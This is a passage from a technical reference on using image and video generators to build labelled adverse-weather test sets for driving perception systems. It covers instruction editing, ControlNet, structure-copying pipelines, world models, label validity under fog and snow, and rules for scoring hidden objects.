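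The generated images were more varied than real driving data. Rothmeier and colleagues measured this with LPIPS, which uses a neural network's features to score how different two images are. Pairs of generated images averaged between 0.73 and 0.81, depending on the weather, against 0.60 for three real driving datasets. Part of that variety comes from viewpoints, some of which may not resemble a car camera's. Small cars, those covering less than 32 × 32 pixels, made up only 10% of the boxes, against 28% in the real datasets. Midjourney often deformed distant cars, and the annotators skipped any they couldn't recognise. A test set made this way would have too few distant cars, which are the first to disappear in fog.

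### How far newer generators have removed the defects

Current generators can usually produce a plausible street. In *IMAGINE-E* (2025), six generators each generated one rainy and one foggy road scene, and human raters scored them between 6.67 and 9.17 out of 10. The remaining faults were in details, such as pedestrians walking down the middle of a foggy road.

People are still much harder to draw than vehicles. In *MagicMirror*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to detect malformed objects and bodies in generated images. OpenAI's GPT-image-1 scored 91 out of 100 for objects but only 45 for people, because the detector flagged 55% of the images of people. That share may be too low, since the detector catches only 62% of the anatomical faults that human annotators mark. The score for objects is less reliable, because only about a third of the detector's flags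 for malformed objects are correct.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *When Composition Doesn't Add Up*, in which people judged 600 images that Midjourney, Imagen and FLUX made from deliberately complicated prompts. About half the images featured people or hands. Most judges found no defect in 136 of the images of objects and scenes, but in only 18 of those with people or hands.

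Image generators have improved slowly at physical consistency. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 recent generators, and all scored below 44 on physical logic and on anatomy, although the leader scored about 65 overall. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) is a harder benchmark, in which an image passes only if it meets every constraint in the prompt. On physical consistency, GPT-Image-1 passed 5.1% of the tasks and GPT-Image-2.5 passed 8.1%. When a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the prompts first, GPT-Image-2.5 passed 25.0%, which suggests that spelling out the physics in the prompt helps. One of the tasks is to generate a compass needle that points at the setting sun, which is similar to generating a glare test scene whose shadows must point away from the sun.

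These figures probably overstate the problem for driving scenes, because the benchmark prompts are deliberately hard and many of the faults are in hands and faces, which are barely visible on a pedestrian 40 pixels tall. But none of these benchmarks re-ran WEDGE's tornado and dust prompts, so a tester should generate a few dozen images of each rare condition and inspect them before committing to a generator.

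More control over the image also reduces defects. *PoseDreamer* (2026) generated people from a specified body pose and filtered out the failures. In a random sample of 100 images, three had faulty hands and none had faulty faces. *Designing streetscapes from street-view imagery using diffusion models* (2026) reports that text alone gave realistic results, but images came closer to real street views when the generator also received a map of where the road should be.

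### What the labels cost

Images from better generators still need labels. If drawing and checking a box takes half a minute, WEDGE's boxes amount to about 138 hours of work. Drawing boxes around the Midjourney cars would take about 111 hours, plus 25 hours to look at 18,000 images for five seconds each. A test set of 1,200 images, the size of the reduced grid of conditions above, would need about 49 hours at WEDGE's roughly five boxes per image. Segmentation takes far longer. ACDC's annotators needed 3.3 hours per image, and at that rate the same 1,200 images would take 3,960 hours, or about two years of work for one person.

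ACDC's annotators could also consult a clear-weather recording of each street. A generated foggy scene doesn't show a real street, so a grey smear that might be a car has no correct label.

Marathe and colleagues labelled headlights in fog and blurred lights at night as vehicles, while Rothmeier and colleagues labelled only what a person could recognise as a car. A detector that reports a car at every pair of blurred lights would score better under the first rule, because the second would count many of those reports as false alarms. The labelling rule therefore has to be written down before anyone draws a box. Marking doubtful objects as regions that the scoring ignores is often the safest choice.

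Some projects use another model to draw the boxes. *High-Quality Proposal Encoding and Cascade Denoising for Imaginary Supervised Object Detection* (2025) describes a training set with images generated by FLUX and boxes drawn by Grounding DINO, a detector that finds the objects named in a text prompt. *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025) uses a similar detector, OWL-v2, and notes that such labels "often vary in quality", though mixing in real training data makes up for much of this. Qian and colleagues used a training method that needs labels only for real images, so they did not have to label their generated ones.

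These automatic labelling shortcuts are unsafe for testing because the labelling model tends to miss the same objects as the system under test. For example, in a generated fog set with 100 pedestrians, the labelling model might find 80 and the system under test 75, including 70 of those 80. The system's recall against the automatic labels would be 70 out of 80, or 88%, but its true recall would be 75%. Its other five correct detections would count as false alarms. Automatic boxes can still save time as a first draft if a person then searches each image for objects the model missed.

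Keeping one real object and generating everything else avoids some of the hand labelling. In *AUTHENTICATION* (2025), the image generator SDXL paints a new scene around a masked object, such as a white car or a truck, with prompts that include fog, glaring sun and dust storms. The mask gives the object's position, so nobody has to draw its box by hand. Any other vehicles the generator adds to the background still need labels.

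### When to use this route

Whole-scene generation makes sense when the test doesn't depend on a particular place or camera and the tester wants many different streets. It suits tornadoes, floods and sandstorms best, because few real photographs of them exist. Many of DALL-E 2's tornado pictures were unrealistic, though, so the tester may have to reject many images.

Generating whole scenes from text is a poor way to measure how much a given kind of weather lowers a score, because the generated street has no real clear-weather version for comparison. The tester can generate clear streets with the same model and prompts, but those need labels too. For a common condition such as moderate rain, it usually takes less work to start from a real photograph that already has labels.

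## Editing real driving images so that their labels still hold

Datasets such as Cityscapes and BDD100K contain thousands of human-labelled photographs taken in clear weather. If a model adds fog to one of them and leaves every car and pedestrian in place, the old boxes and masks are still correct. Editing 300 photographs to show four conditions each would give 1,200 labelled test images. Checking them for damage at two minutes each would take 40 hours, while segmenting the same number by hand would take 3,960 hours.

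An edit also gives the tester a matched pair of images showing the same street and objects, one in clear weather and one in fog. If the detector finds a cyclist in the original but misses her in the edited version, the street, camera and traffic can't be the reason. Real recordings rarely allow this comparison. ACDC's team drove each route twice, but the traffic was different the second time.

All of this depends on the original labels still being correct for the edited image, and generators don't guarantee that. The methods below differ mainly in how much of the original photograph they pass to the generator.

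### Instruction editing and its two guidance scales

Brooks, Holynski and Efros (*InstructPix2Pix*, 2022) trained an open model to edit pictures from written instructions. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on 700 human-written examples, each with a caption, an instruction and an edited caption. GPT-3 then wrote about 454,000 more. For each example, Stable Diffusion generated a "before" and an "after" picture, using a technique that makes the two look alike. The editing model learned to turn the first into the second. Because the similarity was not exact, the model probably also learned to let details change even when the instruction didn't mention them.

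To edit a photograph, the program starts from noise, as in whole-scene generation, but the network also receives the photograph in every denoising round. It predicts the noise three times per round: with no input, with the photograph alone, and with both the photograph and the instruction. If I is the image, T the text and 0 an omitted input, the program combines the predictions like this:

e = e(0,0) + s_I[e(I,0) − e(0,0)] + s_T[e(I,T) − e(I,0)]

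The first bracket is the change in the prediction when the photograph is added, and the second is the further change when the instruction is added. With both scales at 1, everything cancels except e(I,T). Larger scales exaggerate these changes. Suppose the model predicts 0.20 for one value with neither input, 0.50 with the photograph alone, and 0.60 with both. With s_I = 1.5 and s_T = 7.5, the result is 0.20 + 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.40, and more than half of it (0.75) comes from the instruction.

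Raising s_T makes the snow heavier, but it also makes unwanted changes to the street more likely. Raising s_I preserves the layout but weakens the weather, a trade-off that *Focus on Your Instruction* (2023) also describes. Brooks and colleagues usually got the best results with s_T between 5 and 10 and s_I between 1 and 1.5, and they adjusted both for each image. In a test, fixed values with a record of the failures are easier to defend, because adjusting each image makes the severity of the weather depend on what looks good to the person adjusting it.

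Both scales act on the whole image, so neither can keep a particular pedestrian unchanged. Brooks and colleagues list failures that include excessive changes and edits that spread beyond the intended object.

### InstructPix2Pix on driving images

In *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix*, Gurbindo, Brando and colleagues (2025) used Instruct Pix2Pix to make training images for detectors. For fog, they gave it the instruction "Add dense fog to the image." For the other conditions, they used two successive instructions. For rain, they first asked the model what the scene would look like in heavy rain, then told it to add drops on the lens.

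Gurbindo and colleagues kept the text scale, s_T, between 1.25 and 2 to limit invented or missing objects. Those values are far below the range that Brooks and colleagues recommend for s_T and much closer to their range for s_I. Gurbindo and colleagues don't report their s_I value, so anyone reusing these numbers would need to check which setting they belong to.

The team then went through the results by hand and removed images with missing objects or with extreme or unrealistic changes. These are the shares they removed, calculated from their image counts:

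| Condition | CARLA simulator images | BDD100K photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 11.2% | 29.8% |
| Rain | 6.8% | 18.8% |
| Night | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| Snow | not tested | 10.5% |

The instructions and settings for fog and night were the same in both columns, yet edits of real photographs failed about three to four times as often. This may be because real streets are more cluttered. A tester using this model to add fog to real photographs can expect to lose nearly a third of them.

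Gurbindo and colleagues trained each detector twice on the same number of images, once with only clear images and once with edited images making up half or more of the set. The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, first without and then with the edited images. The real test images came from BDD100K for clear weather and from ACDC for the other conditions.

| Test images | Faster R-CNN, CARLA | Faster R-CNN, real | YOLOv10 Medium, real |
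|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.881 → 0.838 | 0.635 → 0.728 | 0.375 → 0.372 |
| Fog | 0.635 → 0.781 | 0.429 → 0.449 | 0.255 → 0.256 |
| Night | 0.556 → 0.717 | 0.345 → 0.413 | 0.182 → 0.169 |
| Rain | 0.680 → 0.688 | 0.348 → 0.375 | 0.192 → 0.182 |
| Snow | not tested | 0.413 → 0.435 | 0.224 → 0.215 |

In the simulator, the edits helped a lot in fog and at night, and two sizes of YOLOv10 also improved in all three bad conditions. The gains on real images were much smaller. Faster R-CNN improved by about 0.02 in fog and snow, where each score has a standard deviation of 0.010 to 0.017, and YOLOv10 Medium mostly got slightly worse.

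Faster R-CNN's largest real gain was in clear weather, even though the edits had replaced half of its clear training photographs. Something other than exposure to bad weather must have contributed, so these results are weak evidence that the edits resemble real fog or snow. The removal rates are more useful to someone building a test set.

### Layout conditioning with ControlNet

Another way to keep objects in place is to give the generator a map of where they are. The standard tool for this is ControlNet, which Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023), in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, attached to Stable Diffusion. They froze the original network and made a trainable copy of the half that reads the image. The copy receives the unfinished image and the prompt, as the original does, plus a conditioning picture such as an edge drawing, a depth map or a segmentation map.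 The output of one block is then

y = F(x; Θ) + Z₂(F(x + Z₁(c); Θ_c))

Here x is the block's input, c is the encoded map, Θ is the set of frozen weights, and Θ_c is the set of weights in the copy. Z₁ and Z₂ are small layers whose weights all start at zero, so at the start of training the second term is zero and the new part doesn't change the old network's output. As training changes the weights in Z₁ and Z₂, the map begins to influence the picture. Zhang and colleagues found that the network started to follow the map quite suddenly, usually within 10,000 training steps.

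To make a foggy version of a labelled photograph, the tester gives the network the photograph's segmentation map and a prompt such as "a city street in dense fog". The map determines where the road and the cars go, and the text determines the weather. The prompt doesn't have to list the cars, because Zhang and colleagues left the prompt blank in half of the training examples so that the network learned to recognise content from the map alone.

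The generated images follow the label maps only loosely. Zhang and colleagues generated images from the maps of ADE20K, a general scene dataset, and used a segmentation network to recover the labels. The network scored an IoU of 0.58 on the real photographs and 0.35 on the generated ones. It may just perform poorly on generated textures, but a gap that large would hide most weather effects.

Small objects are at particular risk because ControlNet shrinks a 512 × 512 map to a 64 × 64 grid, in which a pedestrian eight pixels wide fills a single column. Boxes can also be wrong even when the mask is still correct. A semantic segmentation map shows a row of parked cars as one region, so the generator could draw three cars where there were four.

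ControlNet also receives only the map, not the photograph. The buildings, the paintwork and the pedestrians' clothes all change, so the result and the original photograph are no longer a matched pair.

### Copying structure from the photograph

*Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Gen4Seg, a pipeline that passes on much more of the original image.

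1. LLaVA, a reader model, writes a caption of the photograph.
2. LLaMA 3, a language model, changes only the weather in the caption. In one example, two sheep lying in the grass end up "under a heavy downpour".
3. The program runs the denoising process backwards for 50 steps to find the noise from which Stable Diffusion would approximately recreate the photograph.
4. From that noise, it generates two images side by side. One recreates the original and the other follows the new caption. For part of the process, the program copies internal features and self-attention maps from the first image into the second.
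5. A ControlNet applies the original label map to the edited image.

Self-attention maps record how strongly each part of an image relates to every other part, so the patches of one bus tend to group together. *Plug-and-Play Diffusion Features for Text-Driven Image-to-Image Translation* (2022) introduced the copying method and explains why it needs both features and attention maps. Copying features from a single layer preserved too little structure, while copying them from deeper layers carried over the old appearance along with the shapes. Copying attention maps alone did not preserve which object was which. Too much copying could leave dry asphalt and sharp shadows in a rainy picture.

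Gen4Seg can also confine an edit to a mask, such as when repainting one bus. A penalty, (1 − share)², pushes the network's attention for the edited word into the mask. Here, "share" is the average share of attention that the word gets inside the mask. The program also restores everything outside the mask from the original after each round. Yin and colleagues use the penalty only for edits to single objects, since weather covers the whole frame.

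Masks are better suited to conditions that affect one surface, such as standing water on the road, than to snow. Using a mask to protect pedestrians from a snow edit would keep their bounding boxes valid, but it would leave sharp, snow-free figures in a blizzard and make the test too easy.

The masks preserved structure better than the label map did. When Yin and colleagues measured how far object edits moved the image's structure from the original, restoring the area outside the mask reduced this distance from 0.052 to 0.010, whereas ControlNet alone reduced it only to 0.048. Weather edits don't get this restoration, but they still benefit from the copied features. GenVal, an earlier pipeline that supplied only the label map and the text, changed the street layout in Yin and colleagues' examples.

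In Gen4Seg, Yin and colleagues also ran their photographs through the generator without changing the caption, a control that every matched test should copy. Mean mIoU over 13 segmentation models was 84.4% on the originals, 83.2% on the recreated images and 79.6% on the weather edits. About a quarter of the 4.8-point drop therefore came from passing through the generator. The recreated images are the fairer baseline, and the drop attributable to the edited weather is 3.6 points. Asking a commercial editor to return the same picture unchanged may provide a rough equivalent.

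These results come from everyday photographs in which one object fills at least a fifth of the frame. Yin and colleagues also removed pictures of people facing the camera because the model distorted their faces. A street with a dozen distant pedestrians is a harder case. Short captions worked best for appearance edits. Captions of about 60 tokens (words or parts of words) caused more than twice as much structural change as captions of about 12. Yin and colleagues got that result with Stable Diffusion 2, and newer models handle long prompts better.

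### General image editors

Most testers would now probably start with a general image editor that takes plain instructions. Ruck and colleagues tested four: GPT-Image-1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen Image Edit Plus and Flux Kontext. The tester sends the photograph and a request, with no label map and often no image scale to adjust, so only the wording of the request protects the labels. Ruck and colleagues told every model that the result should be "identical in every way" apart from the weather and that the camera angle must stay the same.

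Some of the wording in the prompts also made the test easier. The fog prompt asked for light fog, and the night prompt required that objects "remain clearly visible". Such phrases help keep the labels accurate by avoiding the conditions in which a detector is most likely to fail. A tester who wants dense fog has to leave them out and accept that more labels will no longer match the images.

The better editors usually produced convincing weather. When the model jury rejected an image by GPT-Image-1 or Qwen, it was usually because the edit had changed the scene's content. In one foggy street, for example, Qwen removed a black car and a white van. Together, the rejection rates and the reasons for rejection suggest that judges objected to altered content in roughly 11% of their verdicts on GPT-Image-1, 8% on Flux, and 4% each on Gemini and Qwen.

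The true rates could well be higher, because a judge looking at a whole street can easily overlook a missing pedestrian 20 pixels tall, but newer editors may do less damage. A tester can measure this by editing a few hundred labelled photographs and counting how many large objects and how many small ones disappear.

### Newer methods: adapters and procedural rain

In *Structure-retained low-rank adapters for weather synthesis*, Wang, Stergiou and colleagues (2026) tried to preserve the original image's layout without ControlNet. They first attached ControlNet to the image generator SDXL and cut off its signal to one part of the network at a time. Objects vanished or became badly distorted when the middle block received no signal, and most of the structure survived when only that block received it. They therefore trained a small adapter for the middle block to replace ControlNet.

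The adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to the existing weights, W = W₀ + BA. If W₀ is 1,000 by 1,000, B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. On 174 photographs of trucks, the adapter preserved more structure than plain SDXL at the same edit strength but produced weaker rain and snow, the same trade-off as with the guidance scales.

SSIM, the measure of structure used here, compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches of the original and edited images. Thick fog lowers the score even if nothing has moved, so a high score may partly reflect faint weather effects. Results for trucks that fill much of the picture also provide little evidence about distant cyclists.

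*Rain Beyond Streaks* (Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues, 2026) takes a stricter approach, without a prompt or image generator. One network estimates depth and another finds the ground. A program then mirrors the scene onto the wet road, places puddles only on ground pixels, adds fog that thickens with distance, and draws ten layers of rain streaks at different depths. The tester sets the intensity as a number, and the team made versions of the Cityscapes validation images at ten levels.

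The method doesn't redraw cars or pedestrians, so none can vanish or change shape. The results also appear realistic enough. In a survey of 77 people, 61% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, compared with 60% for a learned method after the team had first removed its misplaced puddles. For adding rain to labelled photographs, this is a safer starting point than a prompted editor. However, it can't produce snow-covered roads or sandstorms, and an error in the ground map would put a puddle in the wrong place.

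### One photograph, from instruction to reused boxes

Suppose a tester starts with a 2,048 × 1,024-pixel Cityscapes photograph with four labelled objects: a car 12 metres away, a pedestrian at 25, a van at 40 and a cyclist at 60. The condition list specifies fog with 50 metres of visibility. The tester asks for even fog in which things 50 metres away are barely visible, and for every vehicle, person and sign to stay where it is.

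The editor returns a 1,536 × 768 pixel image, so every box coordinate has to be multiplied by 0.75. The pedestrian's box started 800 pixels from the left and 420 from the top, and was 28 wide and 72 high. It now starts at 600 and 315, and is 21 wide and 54 high. If an editor crops the picture, the conversion also needs offsets, and if it stretches the picture, width and height need separate factors. The clear photograph has to be shrunk to the same size, or the lower resolution will cause part of the score difference.

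The next check is alignment. If the editor has shifted the scene four pixels to the side, a perfect detection of a pedestrian 21 pixels wide has an IoU of 0.68 with the old box and fails at a threshold of 0.75. For a car 150 pixels wide, the same shift gives 0.95, so small objects need tighter alignment. Kerbs, poles and window frames near the camera are good reference points because they stay visible longest as fog thickens.

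The tester then looks for each object. The car and the pedestrian are visible, the van and the cyclist are not, and a new figure is standing on the pavement. According to the fog formula from the start of this reference, at 50 metres of visibility the car should keep 49% of its own colour, the pedestrian 22%, the van 9% and the cyclist 3%. Objects stop being visible below about 5%, so the fog should hide the cyclist but not the van.

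A dark doorway just behind the van's position is still faintly visible in the picture. Uniform fog can't hide a nearer object before a farther one of similar contrast, so the editor must have deleted the van. This reasoning is less reliable for a pale grey van, which has little contrast with the fog.

The image fails because the edit deleted a van and added a person. The tester logs it and tries again with a different seed. The second attempt keeps the van and adds nobody, so three boxes carry over unchanged and the tester only has to decide how to handle the cyclist.

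### Which labels fail

Weather can hide what a label describes, so that the label is still true but can't be read from the image. An editor can also change the scene in a way that makes the label false. These two problems can't be told apart from the score alone, but they need to be handled differently.

| Change in the image | Effect of keeping the old labels | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Fog hides a distant car | a miss for a car that nobody could see | apply the rule for hidden objects |
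| Snow covers a lane line | a miss for paint that isn't visible | score visible paint and lane position separately |
| The editor deletes a car | a miss for a car that isn't there | reject the image |
| The editor invents a pedestrian | a correct detection counts as a false alarm | reject the image, or label the pedestrian and leave them out of the paired comparison |
| The editor moves or reshapes an object | a correct box fails the overlap test | redraw the box or reject the image |

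Lane labels are hard to judge after an edit adds snow, because the snow hides the paint but the lane still exists. A driver works out where the lane is from kerbs, parked cars and wheel tracks, and a lane-detection system may be expected to do the same. If so, the original label is still valid for the lane's position, but not for whether its paint is visible. The editor can make the position label wrong too if it draws wheel tracks that run across the original lane.

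Objects that the edit adds are the easiest errors to miss. A tester who checks only whether each original box still contains its object will miss anything added outside those boxes, so someone has to search the whole image.

### Rules for objects nobody can see

The tester can keep the labels of hidden objects, delete them, or mark them as regions to ignore. Suppose a foggy set contains ten pedestrians, three of them hidden. The detector finds six of the seven visible ones, happens to place one box on a hidden one, and makes no other detections.

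| Rule | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every label | 7/10 = 70% | 7/7 = 100% |
| Delete hidden labels | 6/7 = 86% | 6/7 = 86% |
| Ignore hidden objects | 6/7 = 86% | 6/6 = 100% |

A good argument for keeping every label is that a pedestrian hidden by fog is still on the road, and the car could still hit her. Her label is needed to test whether the car should be driving in such fog at all.

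But with edited images, this rule can score a detector unfairly. Real fog usually lets through a little light from a hidden object, and a sensitive camera may record it. A generative editor may have painted plain grey over the same spot, leaving nothing to detect. An edited image therefore can't show whether a system detects objects further through fog than a person can. Physics-based fog preserves more of the signal, although rounding to whole brightness values erases the faintest traces.

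Researchers preparing simulated data often delete the labels of objects that are hard to see. The CARLA simulator outputs boxes even for objects hidden behind others, and Gurbindo and colleagues filtered out these "ghost boxes" by comparing each picture with its segmentation image. But if the label of a barely visible pedestrian is deleted from a test set, a correct detection of that pedestrian counts as a false alarm.

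Ignoring hidden objects avoids both problems and is the best default for measuring the detector itself. ACDC similarly provides a mask of unreadable regions, and Yin and colleagues drop labels from pixels where an automatic filter flags a possible bad edit. But the score should be reported with the number of hidden objects. In the example, reporting only 86% recall would omit the fact that three of the ten pedestrians were hidden.

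People should decide which labelled objects are hidden before the detector runs, because a tester who has already seen the misses will be tempted to excuse them. Two annotators who haven't seen the original image can mark everything they see in the edited one. If neither marks a labelled object, a third person compares the two images and decides whether the weather hid it or the edit removed it.

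Partly hidden objects need a rule too. If only a car's headlights show through the fog, the original box still covers the whole car, so a detector that boxes only the headlights will fail the overlap test. One workable rule is to keep the original box if an annotator can draw a box from the foggy image that overlaps it with an IoU of at least, say, 0.5, and to ignore the car otherwise. The same rules should apply to any real foggy images in the comparison, or a difference in labelling could look like a difference between real and generated fog.

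## Changing the weather in video, several cameras and lidar

An edited photograph with correct labels is enough to test a detector that processes one image at a time. Most self-driving cars also track objects from frame to frame, compare images from overlapping cameras, and combine those images with lidar and radar data. Editing frames one by one disrupts all three processes.

If an editor treats each frame separately, snowbanks can change shape between frames, and puddles and labelled objects can appear and disappear. Suppose a tracker accepts a new object only after three detections in a row, and the editor deletes a pedestrian from every third frame. A perfect detector would find her in 67% of the frames, but the tracker would never confirm her. If each frame instead has an independent 10% chance of losing her, she appears in every frame of a one-second clip at 12 frames a second only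 28% of the time. Reusing the same seed for every frame makes the edits more alike, but it can leave snowflakes fixed in the same place in the image while the car moves.

If each camera's images are edited separately, they can show thick fog ahead and thin fog to the left, or two suns. The lidar scan also won't match the edited images, because it was recorded in clear air. A system that combines the sensors may use lidar to find every car that the fog hides from the cameras, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the fog is harmless.

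### Holding the weather steady over time

Video diffusion models reduce flicker by denoising all the frames of a clip together. Some of their layers compute each frame's features partly from those of the other frames, so a snowbank in frame 10 influences the one in frame 11.

*Controllable Weather Synthesis and Removal with Video Diffusion Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes WeatherWeaver, an editor built on a video diffusion model. One network removes weather from a clip, and a second adds it. At each denoising step, the second network receives the noisy clip, the clear original and six numbers that set the strength of cloud, fog, falling rain, falling snow, puddles and settled snow. The program copies these numbers to every position in every frame, so the requested weather stays the same throughout the clip.

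These controls replace the text prompt and solve some of its problems. A tester can ask for a snow-covered road after the snow has stopped, or increase the fog while holding everything else fixed. But their values have no physical units, so a rain strength of 1.0 doesn't correspond to a specific rate in mm/h.

Matched videos of the same traffic in two kinds of weather hardly exist, so Lin and colleagues assembled training pairs from three sources. A game engine rendered 20,800 pairs of clips, and an image generator produced 1.15 million pairs of still images. For the third source, they collected 4,600 real clips of bad weather and used the removal network to make a clear version of each.

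On 40 test videos, WeatherWeaver scored 0.96 for consistency over time, while four older text-guided editors scored 0.95 or 0.96. The measure compares summaries of whole frames, so a distant cyclist could vanish without changing it much. A comparison with a version without the layers that link frames is more informative, because that version often failed to produce falling raindrops and snowflakes. In the user study, people preferred WeatherWeaver's fog to that of TokenFlow, its closest rival, in 59% of comparisons, its rain in 66% and its snow in 67%, although TokenFlow preserved the structure of the scene slightly better.

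WeatherWeaver struggles with night footage, handles only short clips and doesn't always preserve text or faces, so road signs need checking.

A tester can also start from a real foggy recording and use the removal network to generate the matching clear video. This tests the detector on real fog, which is a considerable advantage. But where the fog hid a car completely, the network can only fill in something plausible, so the labels can't come from the generated video.

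### Keeping several cameras in agreement

*FrozenDrive* (Jeong, Kim et al., 2026) generates all of a car's camera views together from a text prompt. It uses Stable Diffusion with a ControlNet, which receives a map with 3D object boxes, a depth map, the identity of each camera and the car's movement since the previous frame.

In a normal self-attention layer, each patch of an image draws on other patches of the same image. FrozenDrive joins the patches from all n cameras into one list, X = [X₁; X₂; …; Xₙ], and runs the existing layer on it:

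Attention(X) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)V, where Q = XW_Q, K = XW_K and V = XW_V

Q and K determine how much each patch draws on every other patch, V holds the content it draws, and d is a scaling constant. A van that crosses from the front camera's view into the front-right camera's can therefore keep its colour and shape. To link frames over time, the program adds the previous frame's K and V to the current frame's. The weights W are unchanged from Stable Diffusion.

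Jeong and colleagues kept these weights fixed because training on driving data can make a model worse at generating unfamiliar weather. They used nuScenes, a dataset recorded with six cameras and a lidar. It has rain and night scenes but no snow. When they added trainable layers to link the cameras and frames, the model followed the prompt "Snowy weather. Heavy snow." less well.

The FrozenDrive paper also used CLIP to measure how closely images matched the prompted condition. For snow, ordinary clear images scored 0.195 and real snow images 0.271. FrozenDrive's images scored 0.251, closing about 73% of that gap, compared with 43% for DriveArena and 30% for MagicDrive-V2. For rain and night, FrozenDrive's images scored slightly higher than real ones. This may mean that they exaggerate the typical look of rain or night, which is a drawback in a test set.

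Like other ControlNet methods that work from maps alone, FrozenDrive doesn't produce matched pairs with the original photographs.

### What FrozenDrive's night and rain scores measure

Jeong and colleagues trained SparseDrive, a camera-only driving system, on nuScenes images from normal conditions. In other runs, they replaced some of those images with synthetic night or rain versions. They tested each trained version on real night and rain images. NDS is the nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors in properties such as position, size and speed. Path error is the average distance between the system's planned path and the human driver's.

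| Training images | Night mAP | Night NDS | Night path error | Rain mAP | Rain NDS | Rain path error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal only | 6.62 | 15.19 | 1.40 m | 31.60 | 41.20 | 0.75 m |
| With rule-based filters | 7.42 | 13.11 | 1.24 m | 30.76 | 39.90 | 0.76 m |
| With DriveArena | 8.89 | 17.52 | 1.09 m | 33.46 | 45.25 | 0.71 m |
| With MagicDrive-V2 | 12.68 | 17.32 | 1.11 m | 33.93 | 42.20 | 0.73 m |
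| With FrozenDrive | 18.15 | 24.95 | 0.93 m | 35.15 | 44.26 | 0.58 m |

Training on FrozenDrive's images nearly tripled mAP on real night images, from a very low start, and raised it by 3.6 points on real rain images. Training on DriveArena's images gave the best NDS on real rain images. These results don't show that a system would score the same on FrozenDrive's night scenes as on real ones.

Another experiment in the paper addresses that question more directly, and the result is discouraging. Jeong and colleagues regenerated the nuScenes validation scenes from the dataset's maps and bounding boxes, then ran UniAD, another camera-only system, on them. UniAD's mAP was 37.98 on the real images and 21.87 on FrozenDrive's, still the best of eight generators. AP fell from 36.1 to 9.2 for bicycles and from 38.8 to 10.0 for motorcycles.

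That loss of 16 points came from the generator, since nobody had asked for different weather. As with Gen4Seg, the fair baseline is a clear-weather version from the same generator. Even with that baseline, the score for cyclists can't be used if the generator draws them too badly to detect.

### Driving world models that accept weather prompts

A driving world model generates what the sensors would record next, depending on what the car does, so the generated traffic can react if the car brakes. Recorded traffic can't react, as Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) points out, and this is a serious limitation when testing driving decisions. An edited recording is usually enough to test perception alone, and its labels come from people.

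Waymo's demonstrations of its World Model include tornadoes and floods, and also use text prompts to change a scene from dawn to night in six steps and to show cloud, fog, rain, snow and sun. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into matching camera and lidar data for a Waymo car. A tester could therefore start from real footage of a snowstorm, although the lidar data would still be generated. Waymo has published no measurements of how well the generated lidar matches real lidar in bad weather.

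Google DeepMind has since introduced *Genie 4*, a successor to Genie 3, the model on which Waymo's is built. Users can change the weather by text while the scene is running. Genie 4 is a general-purpose simulator, and a tester would still need camera calibration, lidar and object labels.

The British company Wayve has published much more detail about its own model. *GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that produces video for up to five cameras, but no lidar. The user sets the weather and time of day by category or describes the scene in text. To edit a real video, the program adds some noise to it and then denoises it with a different weather setting. The examples show one drive in sunshine, rain and snow, at sunset and at night.

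Russell and colleagues measured image quality, motion and whether vehicles appeared where the boxes placed them, but only on 1,024 clips generated from scratch. They show examples of weather edits to real videos but give no scores for them. Small objects deserve particular attention because GAIA-2 compresses each 448 × 960 frame to a grid of 14 × 30 cells and merges eight frames into one. A pedestrian 20 pixels wide can fit inside a single cell, along with about a third of a second of movement at 25 frames a second.

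Its successor, GAIA-3, has about twice as many parameters (15 billion) and ten times as much training data, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. The magazine also reports more consistent lighting and sharper road signs, both of which would help in weather tests.

NVIDIA's Cosmos family includes models for cameras and lidar. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the driving version, which starts from a map video showing lanes, signs and 3D boxes from the car's viewpoint. A language model writes varied prompts, and a generator makes the front view. A second generator adds up to five more views, and a vision-language model then discards poor results. Each camera gets its own text input, so the weather wording must be the same for all of them. Another model generates lidar from either the map or the camera images.

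Ren and colleagues report that the generated data improved 3D lane detection, 3D object detection and driving. As with FrozenDrive, these gains came from using the data for training. The snowstorms and burning streets appear as examples. These examples suggest that a model trained on driving data can still generate rare weather, since NVIDIA trained this one on about 20,000 hours of video chosen partly for its mix of weather and light.

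Baidu launched Apollo World on November 3, 2026. It produces camera and lidar data in real time and can generate up to 100,000 km of driving a day, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). Baidu's motive is partly cost. Each new version of its driving model needs more than 700,000 km of road testing with a safety operator, according to the head of its world model team in Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026). At its maximum rate, Apollo World could generate that distance in about a week, but the distance doesn't show how accurate its fog or snow is.

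Outsiders have no agreed way to check such accuracy. Stanford HAI's policy brief *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark is adequate for policymakers to judge world models in safety-critical uses.

### What bad weather does to lidar and radar

A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. Fog weakens the light on the way out and again on the way back, so the fraction that survives the round trip to an object at distance d is e^(−2βd). With visibility of 50 metres, β is 0.06 per metre, and the echo from a pedestrian 25 metres away is 5% as strong as in clear air.

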